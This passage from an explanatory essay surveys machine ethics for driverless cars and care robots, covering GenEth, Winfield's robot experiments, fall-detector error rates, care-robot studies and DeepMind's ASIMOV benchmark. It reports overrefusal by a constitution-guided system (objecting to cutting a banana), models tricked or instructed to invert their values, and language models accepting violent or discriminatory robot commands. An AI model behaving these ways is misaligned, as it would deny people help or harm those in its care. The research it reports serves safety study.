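| Speeding to a hospital with a passenger | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Braking for a hay bale with another vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Speeding heavily for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
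| Failing to brake for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

GenEth starts with a principle so loose that it allows every choice, even wrong ones. The program creates examples of wrong choices by reversing the cases. Reversing the first case gives a choice with a −2 on autonomy, which the principle must rule out. The program tightens the principle until it allows the right choices and rules out the reversed ones. After the first case, the principle only has to require that an option not be much worse for the driver's autonomy.

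This rule fails in the case of the drifting driver, where the right answer goes against the driver's autonomy. GenEth therefore adds an alternative clause that also counts an option as better if it does more to keep the car in its lane. If two cases look identical but the ethicist answers them differently, the program flags the contradiction, and the ethicist has to name a new feature or use a finer scale. The scale for harm grew from one degree to two in this way.

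After six cases, the principle prefers an option if at least one of these is true:

- it does more to keep the car in its lane
- it does more to avoid a collision
- it does more to prevent imminent harm
- it does more to keep to the speed limit and is not much worse at preventing harm
- it is not much worse on staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit or preventing harm

This principle is easy to read, and anyone can test it on a new case. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and the car would steer back into the lane if it took control. Taking control is better by the first clause because it does more to keep the car in its lane, but leaving her in control is better by the third because it does more to prevent harm. The principle ranks each option above the other, so the car can't use it to choose.

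The Andersons acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything and that more would refine the principle. Adding this case would probably fix the problem, but somebody has to think of it first, and fixed rules have the same limitation. The principle has an advantage over a neural network with the same flaw, because an outsider can read its clauses and find the mistake by hand.

### How the Andersons tested it

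The Andersons asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions across the four domains and compared their answers with the program's. Of the 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the program's, and a majority of the ethicists agreed with it on every question.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that ethicist's answers, the rate is 95 out of 112, or about 85%. The program had also learned from 60% of the cases in the questions, so agreement on those mainly shows that other ethicists shared the judgements it learned from. The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma that EthEl's rule came from. The Andersons remark that people are also less likely to use such a system in this domain.

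The test was a reasonable first step in 2014, but it only tested answers to written descriptions. An ethicist who reads that a patient has refused her medicine doesn't have to work out, as a care robot would, whether the woman shaking her head is refusing it or hasn't heard.

In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied the approach to a simulated robot and a real one. This version had more actions to choose from: charging its battery, reminding a patient, looking for tasks, engaging with the patient, warning her or notifying an overseer. It ranked these six actions by seven duties. When a reminder was due, for example, the robot reminded the patient because reminding scored +1 on keeping commitments, while every other action scored −1 and notifying the overseer also scored −2 on respecting autonomy.

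The scores depended on a short list of perceptions, such as whether the battery was low, whether the patient had refused her medicine, and whether she had been immobile for a long time. For a patient who had fallen, detecting that immobility would matter more than the seven duties. If the robot failed to detect it, it would rank its actions correctly based on what it had perceived, but would leave to charge its battery instead of helping her. Machine Ethics, the Andersons' project site, lists later work on explanation, public opinion and computational ethics, but neither EthEl nor GenEth seems to have become a product.

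### How often a fall alarm is real

Detecting a fall requires no moral judgement, but missing one can be disastrous. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling*, followed people over 90 for a year. Of those who fell, 30% lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once. Many had a call alarm, but nobody used one in most of the falls that left someone on the floor for a long time. An automatic detector therefore seems like an improvement.

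Suppose that a resident falls twice a year and that a detector catches 95% of falls. (These numbers are invented.) It also raises a false alarm once every five days, perhaps when she drops into a chair or knocks the sensor. In a year there are 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 real alarms and 365 ÷ 5 = 73 false ones. The share of real alarms is

1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 73) ≈ 2.5%

or about 1 in 40. The detector is right about 95% of falls and wrong in 39 alarms out of 40, because falls are rare and there are a great many moments in which something can look like one.

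In a home with 50 such residents, staff would get about ten alarms a day, of which only one every four days or so would be real. At five minutes each, checking the false alarms would take about 300 hours a year. A carer who was washing somebody might understandably finish before going to look, so a resident could be left on the floor even though the detector had picked up the fall.

A robot could reduce the false alarms by going to the resident and asking whether she is all right. If this cancelled nine false alarms in ten, about 7 would remain each year, and roughly 1 alarm in 5 would be real. But some people who have fallen will say they are fine, out of pride or confusion. If one in ten did so and the robot did not call for help, it would raise the alarm for 85.5% of falls instead of 95%. If it called for help anyway, it would override what they said. So even fall detection requires a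 choice between safety and a person's wishes, although a care home could make that choice once, with each resident, before anyone falls.

Fall detectors' reported error rates in real use have been higher than those of the invented detector. Bagalà and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, tested 13 published methods on recordings of 29 real falls. On average, the methods caught 57% of the falls. When used to monitor three people for a day, they raised between 3 and 85 false alarms, whereas the invented detector would raise fewer than one. Lipsitz and colleagues (2016) tested a wearable detector on nursing-home residents. It caught about a fifth of the falls that staff recorded, and more than 80% of its alarms were false.

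That device had a higher share of real alarms than the invented one, but it missed most of the falls. Newer systems with cameras or radar may do much better on both measures. Buyers should ask for results from ordinary residents over several months, because young volunteers dropping onto laboratory mats don't fall the way a frail woman does when she slides slowly down a wall.

### What care robots do now

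The care robots that people use are much simpler than EthEl was meant to become. ElliQ, a tabletop device, chats with older people, suggests activities and reminds them about medicines. New York State's Office for the Aging has given it to hundreds of residents. In South Korea, local governments have handed out thousands of Hyodol dolls, which talk, give reminders and can alert a care worker if they detect no movement for a long time. Some other machines help carers lift people, and others monitor residents in bed.

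In February 2025, Reuters reported on a Tokyo care home where sensors under the mattresses let staff make fewer rounds at night. It also described AIREC, a 150 kg humanoid prototype that can roll a person onto their side, as nurses do to change a nappy or prevent bedsores. AIREC's developers didn't expect it to be ready for care homes until about 2030. Most of these machines follow fixed routines and leave anything difficult to a person, so they are implicit ethical agents.

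Two studies of Japanese nursing homes reached quite different conclusions about how care robots affect staff. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, surveyed the same homes repeatedly. Homes that adopted robots tended to employ more people and keep them longer, especially where the robots did monitoring. Care workers had lighter workloads and spent a larger share of their time on tasks that need a human touch. The homes also used fewer physical restraints and had fewer cases of pressure sores, which suggests that care improved.

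For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright watched one care home try three robots. Staff soon stopped using a lifting machine because it was cumbersome and slow to set up. A humanoid robot led exercise sessions, but a carer had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that residents would join in. One resident became so attached to Paro, a robot seal, that she wouldn't eat or go to bed without it. Overall, the robots made more work, because somebody had to fetch them, clean them, explain them to residents and watch what happened.

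Both studies can be right, because Lee and colleagues found the strongest results for monitoring, which runs in the background, while Wright studied machines that someone has to wheel into the room. Lee and colleagues' survey can't show that the robots caused the improvements, since a well-run home may be more likely both to buy robots and to treat its staff well. Wright's evidence is more detailed but comes from one home. The lifting machine's problem was that it was slow, and neither study shows whether a robot that weighed moral considerations would have done better, because none of the robots studied did.

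### Whether completed tasks add up to care

Suppose all of this worked. A robot brings the meals, the patient takes her pills, and someone comes whenever she falls. Several philosophers think she might still not be well cared for.

*In the Hands of Machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) points out that a cleaner may be the only person an older resident talks to all day. A robot that cleans just as well would take that conversation away, and nobody would record the loss, because conversation was never one of the cleaner's tasks. Sparrow and Sparrow also doubt that a robot can meet emotional needs. If a lonely man feels better because he believes a robot is fond of him, his comfort depends on a mistake.

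In *Designing Robots for Care* (2013), the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe turns a similar concern into a method for designers. She uses the political theorist Joan Tronto's account of good care, which requires attentiveness to a need, responsibility for meeting it, competence in doing so, and responsiveness to how the person receives the care. A robot that lifts a patient by itself may be competent, but the nurse is no longer holding the patient or looking at her face. An exoskeleton that strengthens the nurse's arms helps the nurse lift the patient while keeping that contact.

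A nurse who lifts a patient often notices a bruise or a wince that she wasn't looking for. If a care home gives the lifting to one machine and the meals to another, each may do its job perfectly while nobody notices that the patient is getting thinner and more withdrawn.

Shannon Vallor's *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011) adds that caring is good for carers too, because it builds their moral skill and teaches them that they will also depend on others. But Vallor accepts that exhausted carers can't care well, so a robot that takes over some of the burden might help them go on caring.

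The alternative to a care robot may be no care at all. Japan's health ministry expects the country to be short of about 570,000 care workers by 2040. If a woman lives alone and no nurse is coming, a machine's reminder could keep her from missing a dose of medicine, and even an imperfect fall detector could keep her from spending a night on the floor. Some people would also rather have a machine than a stranger help them on the toilet.

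The worry about false affection may be less serious than it sounds, too. Moyle and colleagues (2017) ran a trial of Paro with 415 people with dementia in Australia. Those with the robot seal showed more pleasure and less agitation in video recordings than those with usual care. But on most measures it did little better than the same seal with its robotics switched off. If a plush toy gives nearly as much comfort, most of the comfort probably doesn't come from the robot's imitation of feelings. (The result also makes an expensive robot seal harder to justify.)

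The reply is strongest for people who would otherwise be alone now, and weaker as a plan for the next 20 years, because a shortage of carers depends partly on pay, working conditions and immigration, which governments can change. Even Formosa and Ryan accept that robots for isolated older people could be used to justify human neglect. They think this is a reason to be cautious about where such robots are used, but not a reason never to build them.

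Much therefore depends on whether robots add to human care or replace it. In 2024, for example, Japan relaxed the staffing minimum for some care homes that use monitoring technology, from one worker for every three residents to 0.9, provided the homes can show that neither residents nor staff suffer. A home with 60 residents could then employ 18 people instead of 20. Residents may get more attention than before if the sensors save more work than those two people did, but if they save less, the home will detect problems better while having fewer people to respond to them.

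## How machines given moral rules have performed

The care robots now in use don't weigh moral considerations, so the evidence on whether weighing them reduces harm comes mostly from laboratories. Much of it covers the answers machines give rather than how they act. For example, ethicists checked GenEth by comparing its choices with their own on paper. Alan Winfield's experiments are an exception, because they tested how robots moved.

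### A robot that steers others away from a hole

In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a way to predict what would happen to itself and others, and a rule for using the predictions. Other robots of the same type stood in for people. The arena contained a virtual hole 60 cm square, which the stand-ins couldn't detect.

Every half second, a program that Winfield and colleagues call a consequence engine simulated about 30 possible next actions, looking ten seconds ahead. They explain the rule with a simpler case, in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole and the robot has four options. The scores run from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

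| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A robot that protected only itself would turn left or stand still. Under the rule, the robot protects itself only if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the person. Here it turns right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole.

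When the available actions put the person in different amounts of danger, the rule ignores the robot's own safety. Suppose one action would destroy the robot and leave the person's danger at 3, while another would leave the robot unharmed and her danger at 4. The robot would destroy itself to spare her a slightly harder bump. Losing a cheap robot hardly matters, but destroying a car would endanger any passenger inside.

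The team ran three sets of trials. When the robot was alone, it always avoided the hole. When one stand-in was heading for the hole, the robot cut across its path, and in every run the stand-in's own collision avoidance turned it away.

In the third set, two stand-ins approached the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. In a blog post with the same title, Winfield (2014) explained that the robot clearly had time to save one. But it would start towards one stand-in, detect the other and change course, which took too much time. When it did save a stand-in, small differences in the robots' starting times and positions had usually broken the tie.

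These trials tested whether a robot can predict and choose, but not whether it can recognise danger. Overhead cameras supplied everyone's position, and a laptop ran simulations into which the team had already programmed the hole.

### More capable or more ethical

Formosa and Ryan quote Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky's comment on these experiments that making the robot more capable would have solved its problem, but making it "more ethical" would not. Formosa and Ryan reply that greater capability helps but can't remove every choice between people, the same reply they give to the case for safe design.

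A third possible explanation is that the robot kept switching between the stand-ins for humans. Across the 33 runs there were 66 stand-ins, and the robot saved 22. If it had picked one at random in each run and kept going, it would have saved at least 33, assuming that there was always time to save one. This would have required only a rule against switching, not better motors or values. Winfield and colleagues considered a rule for choosing between the two but left it out because they thought the choice should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot facing an exact tie chooses at random and sticks to its choice.

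Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky seem right that better values wouldn't have helped the robot, since the stand-ins were interchangeable and there was no moral reason to prefer either. Extra speed might not have been enough, though, because a faster robot can also switch back and forth. Formosa and Ryan's reply applies to a case the experiment didn't include, in which there is time to save only one of two people and they differ in some way that might matter.

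### Changing one line of code

Two years later, the same kind of design produced a robot that harmed the person it was supposed to help. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes a version of the shell game, in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball. Two humanoid robots about 60 cm tall played the parts of the player and her assistant. Only the assistant knew which of two buttons on the floor was correct.

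About once a second, the assistant predicted which button the player was heading for and considered five actions: going to either button, pointing at either button, or doing nothing. For each action, it scored where each robot would end up:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the final distance from the wrong button. A player who ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one who ends up a metre away scores almost 1. The assistant then took the action with the highest value, and one line of code determined whose score counted:

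- the ethical robot used the player's score
- the competitive robot used its own score
- the aggressive robot used the player's score with a minus sign in front

The ethical robot waved and pointed when the player headed for the wrong button, and otherwise left her alone. The competitive robot went straight to the correct button itself. The aggressive robot pointed to the wrong button if the player was heading for the correct one, and did nothing if she was already heading for the wrong one.

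Any machine that ranks outcomes will seek the worst ones if somebody reverses the ranking. A driverless car without any explicit ethics presumably has a penalty for hitting pedestrians, and reversing that would be terrible too. The ethical robot also has a model of what the player wants and how she will react, which makes it possible to mislead her. The sabotage also depended on trust, because the player was programmed to go wherever the assistant pointed. A person might stop listening after losing twice, but a patient with dementia might keep following the robot's directions.

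The experiment changed Winfield's mind. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he lists three risks. A manufacturer might build in unethical behaviour to exploit its customers, a user or technician might choose bad settings, or hackers might change the rules for a whole fleet of cars. He considers hacking the most serious risk and writes that it raises grave doubts about putting ethical decision-making into driverless cars. He also thinks explicitly ethical robots are uniquely vulnerable, because their behaviour depends on a small number of rules. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test whether robots with explicit ethics are easier to corrupt than robots without them.

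One protection he discusses is to have the robot check its rules against a secure server and switch off its explicit ethics if the check fails. This only makes sense if the robot is acceptably safe without explicit ethics. So even a designer who wants a robot to make moral judgements needs the guards, sensors and limits that van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend.

### Asking language models which instructions are bad

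Winfield's robots could handle only the situations their programmers had set up. Roboticists now use language models, which have learned from huge amounts of text and often images, to interpret scenes and instructions. Designers can therefore write moral rules in English.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such models can identify instructions a robot shouldn't follow. Its benchmark, Google DeepMind's ASIMOV, covers common-sense hazards that are hard to list in full, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with an allergy.

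The questions with pictures began with ordinary scenes filmed by robots and people doing everyday tasks. A language model proposed a dangerous change to the scene, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The language model then wrote several contexts for the picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. For example, picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing the dinner table.

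The text questions came from injury reports collected by about 100 American hospitals. In one question, a school custodian who has just mopped a hallway decides whether to put out "Wet Floor" signs before leaving. Another part of the benchmark contains dilemmas, including trolley problems and scenes from science fiction.

ASIMOV contains almost three million instructions but only 1,140 human labels. A model judges whether an instruction is undesirable, and its score is the share of its answers that match those labels. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with human raters about hazards in text and pictures, and a model doesn't have to move anything to score well.

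### What a robot constitution added

Sermanet and colleagues also tested *constitutions*, which are lists of rules in ordinary language that the model reads before it answers. To prevent the bad instructions, they had a model write rules such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being" and combine the rules into longer documents.

The model could also amend a rule by generating a situation in which following it would be wrong. Asimov's First Law, for example, might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because an incision is an injury. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead. This automates part of the search for cases that designers didn't foresee, although it finds only those the model can generate.

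They report a top score of 84.3%, but this is the average of two quite different tests. In the normal test, the model answered as usual. In the adversarial test, it had instructions to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying any constitution it had. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Rules | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
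| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The normal column matters most for a robot that nobody has tampered with, and the top-ranked constitution improved that score by about four percentage points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Sermanet and colleagues asked the model whether an instruction violated the rules when it had a constitution, but whether the instruction was undesirable when it didn't. They admit the second question is more ambiguous. They also compared 339 constitutions, so the top-ranked one is likely to look somewhat better than it is.

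On the injury questions, a constitution with six generated rules raised Gemini's score from 89.7% to 94.7%. These questions had only 163 human labels, so the improvement is about eight answers. Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's score to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%, so a manufacturer can't assume that rules that helped one model will help another. Both models are now old, and current ones may do much better with or without rules.

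The constitutions made a much bigger difference in the adversarial test, which resembles Vanderelst and Winfield's minus sign. Long, specific constitutions generally held up best. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that this is because a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" can be applied without any idea of what is good. But that is an ordinary safety rule, so the result supports fixed limits at least as much as it supports moral judgement.

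The top-ranked constitution was also about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, and reading it before each decision would slow a robot down. Someone who could reverse the model's values might be able to rewrite its constitution too. Sermanet and colleagues have proposed, but not built, a separate, protected "safety brain" to hold the constitution.

Sermanet and colleagues also tested whether a second model could catch bad commands. In an earlier study, researchers had tricked language models into giving dangerous orders to a self-driving robot, such as hitting a pedestrian or driving off a bridge. Sermanet's team showed the second model commands from seven of these situations. It caught five with a plain prompt and no constitution. It caught all seven, still without a constitution, when the prompt included an instruction to reason first and a reminder that the situation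 was real. Some constitutions also led to a perfect score, but on this small test they did no better than the reasoning prompt.

### Refusing too much

In a single accuracy score, rejecting a harmless instruction counts the same as accepting a harmful one. In a live demonstration, one of Sermanet and colleagues' systems objected to cutting a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. One of the generated rules was that a robot should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision. A care robot that refused harmless tasks like these would fail to give people help they need, such as making breakfast.

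The top-ranked constitution got about 12% of the benchmark's answers wrong. Suppose a care robot misjudges harmless and harmful instructions alike at that rate, and gets 200 instructions a day, two of them harmful. It would reject about 24 harmless instructions a day and catch fewer than two harmful ones. Most everyday instructions are easier than benchmark questions, so a real robot would probably refuse fewer. But the staff would still learn to override it, just as they learn to ignore false fall alarms.

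### Video, robot bodies and action

ASIMOV has had two successors. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which has questions about injuries in text, physical constraints in images, and danger in generated video. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on a family of robot models, gives a sample question about which physical injury is most likely in a given scenario. That is closer to what a robot needs to know than whether an instruction is undesirable, but the model still chooses its answer from a list.

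According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, the new benchmark revealed three weaknesses. Models understood danger better in text than in video. None reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body, such as its reach or the force it may use. Small models that run on the robot scored lower than large ones in a data centre.

A car has to recognise danger in moving images and can't wait for a response from a data centre. A lifting robot has to determine how hard it may grip. A large model's good score on written descriptions therefore probably overstates how well a robot would do in someone's bedroom.

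Google DeepMind added a third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 release on 30 July 2026. According to *ARC*, it measures how a model behaves under test conditions, but it doesn't certify a whole robot or determine what a robot may do at a particular site. *ARC* has its own certification scheme to promote, but the distinction is sound, because a robot can still drop a patient if its model chooses the right action but its gripper is too weak.

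*Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes several layers of protection, from reasoning about safety before acting to low-level collision avoidance. At least one major developer therefore combines safe design with something close to moral judgement, which makes it harder to tell how much each layer contributes.

### Instructions that language models accepted

Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, looked for the worst instructions a model would accept rather than its average score. They asked several language models to make decisions for robots that deal with people. Some models accepted dangerous, violent or unlawful instructions, including taking away people's mobility aids. The models also treated people differently because of who they were. In one result, "mute" people were labelled untrustworthy but "able-bodied"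 people were not.

This study measured written responses from models that have since been replaced, and no robot actually took a wheelchair away. But the example shows that an average can hide a serious failure, since a model might agree with human raters about nine hazards in ten and get the tenth disastrously wrong. Taking a wheelchair away also injures nobody, so a safety check would miss the wrong, as it would with Fossa's robot that keeps feeding a patient.

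A designer could forbid robots to remove mobility aids, and probably should. Discrimination would be harder to prevent with a rule, because it might appear only as a slightly slower response to some patients. Adding a language model to a robot can therefore create a moral problem that a simple machine such as a pill dispenser doesn't have, since a pill dispenser doesn't judge who is trustworthy.

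### Language models on crash dilemmas

Researchers have also given language models the kind of crash dilemma that the Moral Machine survey put to the public. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2024), Kazuhiro Takemoto tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Their preferences broadly resembled those of the survey's respondents, such as sparing people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. But the models tended to be more uncompromising, and might choose an option nearly every time when most people only leaned towards it. In a 2025 follow-up covering 52 models, Ahmad and Takemoto found that larger open models generally came closer to human answers, though newer versions weren't always closer than older ones.

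These studies measure agreement with survey respondents, which is a doubtful goal for a car. A model that matched the public perfectly would favour the young over the old, which German law forbids.

Like the survey's respondents, the models received a full description of who was in the road and what each option would lead to. Their answers therefore don't show that a car could work out these details from its sensors, or that it would hurt fewer people.

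### What a fair test would compare

To find out whether moral judgement reduces harm, researchers would have to run the same machine with and without it on the same tasks. Winfield's first trial didn't make this comparison, because it used the robot alone. The team could have kept a stand-in in the arena and switched the ethical rule off. The stand-in would presumably have gone into the hole every time, because it couldn't detect the hole. A harder comparison would have been with a robot simply told to block anything that approached the hole. If that robot had saved as many stand-ins, the consequence engine would have added nothing on this task.

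The version without moral judgement should also be as good as its designers can make it, with sensible defaults, a ranking of bad options for emergencies and a way to call for help. Its engineers should get as much time to fix its mistakes as the other team gets to improve the moral reasoning. Otherwise the version with moral judgement could do better just because more work went into it.

Both versions also need the same sensors, speed and strength, and the researchers should record what each one detected before it acted. They could then rerun the hard cases with both machines given the correct facts. If the moral version did better only with those facts, as might have happened in the Cruise crash, the money would be better spent on perception.

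The results should list injuries, unmet needs, overridden wishes and needless refusals separately. A robot might make sure no one misses a pill by nagging patients who have good reasons to refuse, and a single score would not show this.

Public roads are a poor place to run such a test on cars. At the crash rate the IIHS found for Waymo, researchers would need nearly 1.2 billion miles with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in reportable crashes, by the usual statistical standard. That is more than four times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. Few crashes involve a moral choice, so the difference would probably be smaller than 10%. Researchers would have to recreate difficult situations on test tracks and in simulations, with other road users who react to the car.

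Care robots would be much easier to test. If the version with fixed rules failed in 10% of staged situations and the version with moral judgement in 5%, testing each in about 430 situations would probably be enough to detect the difference. Actors could play patients in a mock flat. One might refuse her tablets because they make her sick, another because she is confused, and a third might seem to refuse only because she hasn't heard the question. Experienced carers should write the situations, and neither engineering team should see them before the trial.
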